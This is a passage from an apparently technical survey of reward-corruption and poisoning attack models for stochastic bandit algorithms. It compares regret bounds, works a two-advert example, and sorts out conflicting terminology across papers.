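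| Coin, rewards from 0 to 1 | probability ε of a false reward | either | clean | nothing | Δ log T / ((1 − ε)Δ − ε)² | the same |
| Coin, false rewards of any size, Gaussian arms | probability ε of a false reward | either | clean | ε and the variance | Δ log T / (Δ − Δ_min)² | the same |
| Heavy tails | average of \|reward\|^p, at u | no attacker | clean | p and u | log T × (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) | the same |

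The two coin rows and the shift row apply only when the quantity squared in the denominator is positive and the gap is at most about one standard deviation. If that quantity is not positive, every algorithm can suffer regret of order ΔT. The lower bound for the shift follows from the same two-world comparison as the coin bounds, since the attacker can bring the observed means to within Δ − 2b of each other.

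### The two adverts under each model

For the adverts with click probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the attacker's changes total either 1,000 or 50,000 over a million page views. Then b is 0.001 or 0.05 in the shift model, and ε is 0.001 or 0.05 in the coin models. If false rewards can have any size, the totals count the page views with false rewards. The table gives the best upper bounds, omitting constants. The platform can lose at most 200,000 clicks.

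| Model | Arms | Total of 1,000 | Total of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | clicks | 69 | 69 |
| Heavy tails, no attacker | p = 1.5, u = 1, gap 0.2 | 345 | 345 |
| Per-round shift | clicks | 70 | 280 |
| Coin, false clicks | clicks | 70 | 140 |
| Coin, false rewards of any size | Gaussian, variance 1, gap 0.2 | 71 | 600 |
| Adversarial bandit, observed regret | clicks | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| Budget before the draw, observed regret | clicks | 330 | 1,410 |
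| Budget before the draw, clean regret | clicks | 1,070 | 50,100 |
| Budget after the draw, C known | clicks | 2,070 | 100,100 |
| Budget after the draw, C unknown | clicks | 2,000,000: **exceeds the largest possible loss** | 5 billion: **exceeds the largest possible loss** |

The same 1,000 changes can therefore add about one click to the bound or make it useless. The bound of 100,100 is also useless in practice, because tossing a coin in every round loses 100,000.

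Constants can change these figures considerably. For the Gaussian arms with 50,000 false page views, the exact leading term in *CRIMED* gives a regret of about 1,900 instead of 600. With its constants included, the bound for a known budget of 50,000 also exceeds the largest possible loss.

### Which models contain which

If one attacker can do everything another can with no more corruption, any upper bound on regret against the first also holds against the second, and any lower bound against the second also holds against the first.

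An attacker who acts after the learner picks an arm is stronger than one who acts before, in that they can avoid changing the rewards of arms the learner doesn't pull.

The earlier attacker can also copy the later one, but this uses more budget. Before each draw, it replaces every arm's reward with the value the later attacker would substitute if the learner drew that arm, so the learner sees the same data. If the attacker's target is an advert that the platform shows in 1% of page views, this takes about 100 times as much budget. In the coin models, changes don't count against a budget, so the attacker's timing makes no difference.

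Suppose that, under the fractional model, each of a million page views is independently made false with probability 5%. The number of false views then has a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 218. The probability that it reaches 51,000 is less than one in 100,000, so any algorithm that withstands a budget of 51,000 false views also withstands this random attack, except in those rare cases. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which studies attacks after the draw, calls the fractional model "distinct from (and complementary to)" its own, but notes that its algorithms also work under the fractional model when each change is bounded.

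Using them that way gives up the better guarantee. Gupta and colleagues point out that the coin amounts to shifting every mean by up to ε, and derive a regret of order εT plus the usual learning term. That order is right if the gaps can take any value, but for two adverts with a gap of 0.2 it gives a regret of about 50,000 clicks, while the coin bound gives 140.

A budget of bT also covers the shift model, just as loosely. The shift model covers the coin model much more tightly. False clicks move a mean μ by at most ε times the larger of μ and 1 − μ, so for these adverts a coin with ε = 0.05 can move each mean no further than a shift of b = 0.03 can. Both leave an observed gap of 0.14.

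In 2014, Seldin and Slivkins proposed a model in which the attacker may change at most a fixed share of each arm's observations up to any round. Gupta and colleagues consider this very restrictive because it rules out almost any early attack. In the example of the two adverts, the attacker cannot change either arm's observations before round 20. Zimmert and Seldin observe that the model is a special case of a budget that grows with T, so their bound for budgets is no longer logarithmic. They also say that their earlier proof of a logarithmic bound for this model was wrong. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) lowered the regret on random rewards of EXP3++, the algorithm designed for this model, but the improved version lost its special guarantee for the model and has only the general one for adversarial rewards.

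**From a budget to the adversarial bandit.** *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) describes corruption as an interpolation between random and adversarial bandits. With C = 0 the rewards are random, and with C = T the attacker can replace all of them. The Tsallis-INF bound on observed regret grows with √C until it reaches the √(KT) bound for the adversarial bandit, and more corruption doesn't raise it further. For the two adverts, this happens at about C = 26,000, ignoring constants.

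Clean regret has no such limit. With a budget of 200,000, the attacker can lower the better advert's click rate to 0.4 in every round, and then every algorithm loses 100,000 clicks in one of the two possible cases.

The √C bound for Tsallis-INF shows that at least one best-of-both-worlds algorithm can make use of the middle of this range, so some papers' descriptions of these algorithms do not hold for all of them. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such algorithms treat a slightly corrupted problem as a fully adversarial one, and *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* called their adversary's budget "all-or-nothing".

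**From heavy tails to a shift.** Suppose the average of |reward|^p is at most u, and the learner clips every reward to [−B, B]. As with the truncated mean, this changes an arm's mean by at most u/B^(p−1), as if an attacker had shifted each reward by that amount. Shifting each arm by at most Δ/4 leaves at least half of the gap Δ, so B = (4u/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) is large enough. For u = 1 and Δ = 0.2, B is 20 when p = 2 and 400 when p = 1.5.

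The noise term is the same as for the truncated mean, so the arms separate after on the order of B^(2−p) log T / Δ² pulls. Substituting B and dropping constants gives a regret of log T × (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)), the same order as robust UCB. But a fixed B requires a lower limit on the gap, which robust UCB doesn't need.

A fixed B also limits the damage from false rewards. For p = 2 and u = 1, false rewards that occur with probability ε move the mean of the clipped rewards by at most ε(B + 1). The total shift is at most 1/B + ε(B + 1). This bound is smallest at B = 1/√ε, where it equals 2√ε + ε. With ε = 0.001 the shift is at most 0.064, so a gap of 0.2 between two arms can still be detected. With ε = 0.05 the shift can be 0.5, which is enough to hide that gap. No other method would do much better, since an attacker who controls 5% of the observations can hide a gap of about 0.46 between two such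 arms.

Clipping is simplest when the learner knows the range of genuine rewards. Di and Gu cap each change to a reward at 1, but they say this is only for convenience. The unaltered rewards in their model lie between −2 and 2, so the learner can clip each observed reward to that range, which limits the effect of any change to 4. A budget model with changes of any size is therefore no harder than one with bounded changes, up to constants.

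### An algorithm in the wrong model

A platform may know that 5% of its page views are false but not whether an attacker picks them. It could run plain UCB or widen its confidence intervals to allow for a corruption budget of 50,000. The table shows how much it can lose with each choice over a million page views.

| Algorithm | A coin picks the false page views | The attacker picks 50,000 of them |
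|---|---|---|
| UCB | at most 1,130 | almost 200,000 |
| Elimination widened for C = 50,000 | 100,000 | at most 100,000 |

UCB fails against the attacker because erasing about 104 clicks on the better advert is enough to mislead it. The widened algorithm fails against the coin because its confidence intervals are too wide. Even after it has shown each advert 500,000 times, its confidence radius is 0.107, so it drops an advert only if the two averages differ by more than 0.215. The true gap is 0.2, and the coin reduces it to as little as 0.14, which still favours the better advert. The algorithm therefore never drops the worse advert and does exactly as well as choosing between them at random.

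If the platform widens its intervals for a budget of only 1,000, the algorithm can still handle the coin. It drops the worse advert after at most about 26,500 showings of each and loses about 5,300 clicks. Its theorem doesn't apply, because there are 50 times as many false page views as the budget allows for, but they are spread evenly and so never reverse the order of the averages. With the same setting, the platform can lose almost everything to an attacker who makes 50,000 changes where they do the most damage.

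### Three things that change the order of regret

Regret depends on whether the attacker can concentrate its changes. A bandit algorithm makes its important decisions on little data, so a few hundred well-placed changes do more damage than tens of thousands spread evenly. An attacker that chooses its rounds freely can force a loss proportional to C. If a coin flip decides which rounds it can change, regret remains logarithmic as long as the gap is above the threshold.

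However, an attack on UCB needs a minimum budget to succeed. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, once t is large enough, whatever rewards it sees. With two adverts and a million page views, that is at least 13 showings of each. UCB's regret therefore grows more slowly than T against any attack whose total grows more slowly than log T, so the known attacks on UCB with clicks use budgets of the smallest possible order.

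If the attacker sees which arm the learner chose before corrupting the reward, and the learner knows the corruption budget C, the unavoidable regret from the attack is multiplied by the number of arms, K. This matters little with two adverts, but with 100 arms and C = 1,000 the regret rises from order 1,000 to order 100,000. The guarantees of BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF also no longer hold, because they rely on random choices that the attacker can't see in advance.

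**Whether the learner knows the limit.** Knowing C hardly matters against an attacker who acts before the draw, because Tsallis-INF reaches regret of order C + log T / Δ without it. Against an attacker who acts after the draw, not knowing C raises the regret due to the attack from KC to KC² for an algorithm with √T regret on clean data. An attacker who acts after the draw and an unknown C therefore do much more harm together than either does alone. For C = 1,000, the bound in the example is about 1,000 clicks when the attacker acts before the draw, about 2,000 when the attacker acts after the draw and C is known, and 2 million when C is also unknown.

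Knowing the limit also matters when false rewards can have any size, because the learner then needs an upper bound on ε below one half. It matters for heavy-tailed rewards too, because not knowing p or u raises the worst-case regret for p = 2 from order √T to order T^(2/3).

In the coin models, going from false clicks to false rewards of any size raises the bound in the example only from 140 to 600, as long as the genuine rewards are Gaussian and the learner uses a suitable estimator. The bound rises much more if the genuine rewards can also have heavy tails.

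A learner can avoid all three factors if it can check some rewards, for example by auditing them or receiving them over a secure channel. Rangi and colleagues have the learner verify every reward until it is confident which arm is best, then play that arm from then on without looking at the rewards. The regret is of order log T / Δ however much the attacker changes, and the number of checks is of order log T / Δ², or about 345 for the two adverts. No algorithm can restore logarithmic regret with fewer than order log T checks.

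A fixed allowance of N checks is less useful if the gaps may be small. The learner can't detect gaps smaller than about √(K/N) with N checks, and it may lose that much in every round. Against an unlimited attacker, its worst-case regret is therefore at least of order T√(K/N), which is about 14,000 clicks for 10,000 checks and two arms.

### Where the labels conflict

Few papers compare the models directly, and those that do use the same words for different things, especially the words for timing. Wang and colleagues take "medium" and "strong" (also called "adaptive-online" and "adaptive-offline") from the theory of online algorithms, where a "weak" adversary fixes everything in advance. Rangi and colleagues compare three types of attacker, and the one they call "weak" is the one Wang and colleagues call "medium". Di and Gu likewise use "weak corruption" for changes made before the draw.

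Rangi and colleagues also distinguish budgets that hold on every run from budgets that hold only on average. For the attacks described here, the distinction changes only constants. An attacker whose total corruption averages 100 can stop once it reaches 1,000, and by Markov's inequality it reaches that limit in at most one run in ten.

Research on the coin model ranks attackers as oblivious, prescient or malicious, based on what they know about the true rewards and the coin rather than whether they see the arm. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) uses the same ranking for arms with several kinds of reward. It suggests that a prescient attacker is a good model of someone tampering with an existing dataset, and a malicious one of a hacker who picks data points by their values. "Oblivious" therefore has at least three meanings. In the coin model, an oblivious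 attacker doesn't know the true rewards. In Wang and colleagues' terms, it doesn't react to the learner's choices. Rangi and colleagues call their attack oblivious because it overwrites rewards with 0 regardless of their value, although it depends on which arm the learner pulled.

The budget C usually means the total size of the changes, but *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), on contextual bandits, uses it for the number of corrupted rounds. In that paper, the attacker picks the rounds in advance and may falsify the context as well as the rewards. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* describes Lykouris and colleagues' C as a number of corrupted samples, and Gupta and colleagues introduce it as a number of rounds before defining it by size. Size and count agree for clicks, but not in general. For example, shifting every reward by 0.05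 for a million rounds gives C = 50,000 by size and C = 1,000,000 by count. If each change is at most 1, the size never exceeds the count, so a bound in terms of size implies the same bound in terms of the count, but not the other way round.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* uses C to measure how much the average constraints, such as spending limits, drift over time, not how much rewards are altered. The losses may change arbitrarily without affecting C. Zimmert and Seldin use C for the constant in their general inequality, which is twice the budget when the attack is budget-bounded.

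Rangi and colleagues use "contamination" for the total size of the changes, but in the coin literature it means a share of the observations. Guan and colleagues use "unbounded" for the size of one change, while *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses it for an adversary whose total is unlimited. ε is the share of false observations in one line of work and the amount by which the moment order exceeds 1 in another, and Basu and colleagues use it for both in the same paper. They also label the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues "stochastic" and a related one by Bogunovic and colleagues "adversarial", although they write that the adversary in both models reacts to the history.

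A bound can look better than it is when papers define regret differently. Zimmert and Seldin present their √C bound as an improvement on the KC bound of Gupta and colleagues, but the √C bound is on observed regret and the KC bound is on clean regret.
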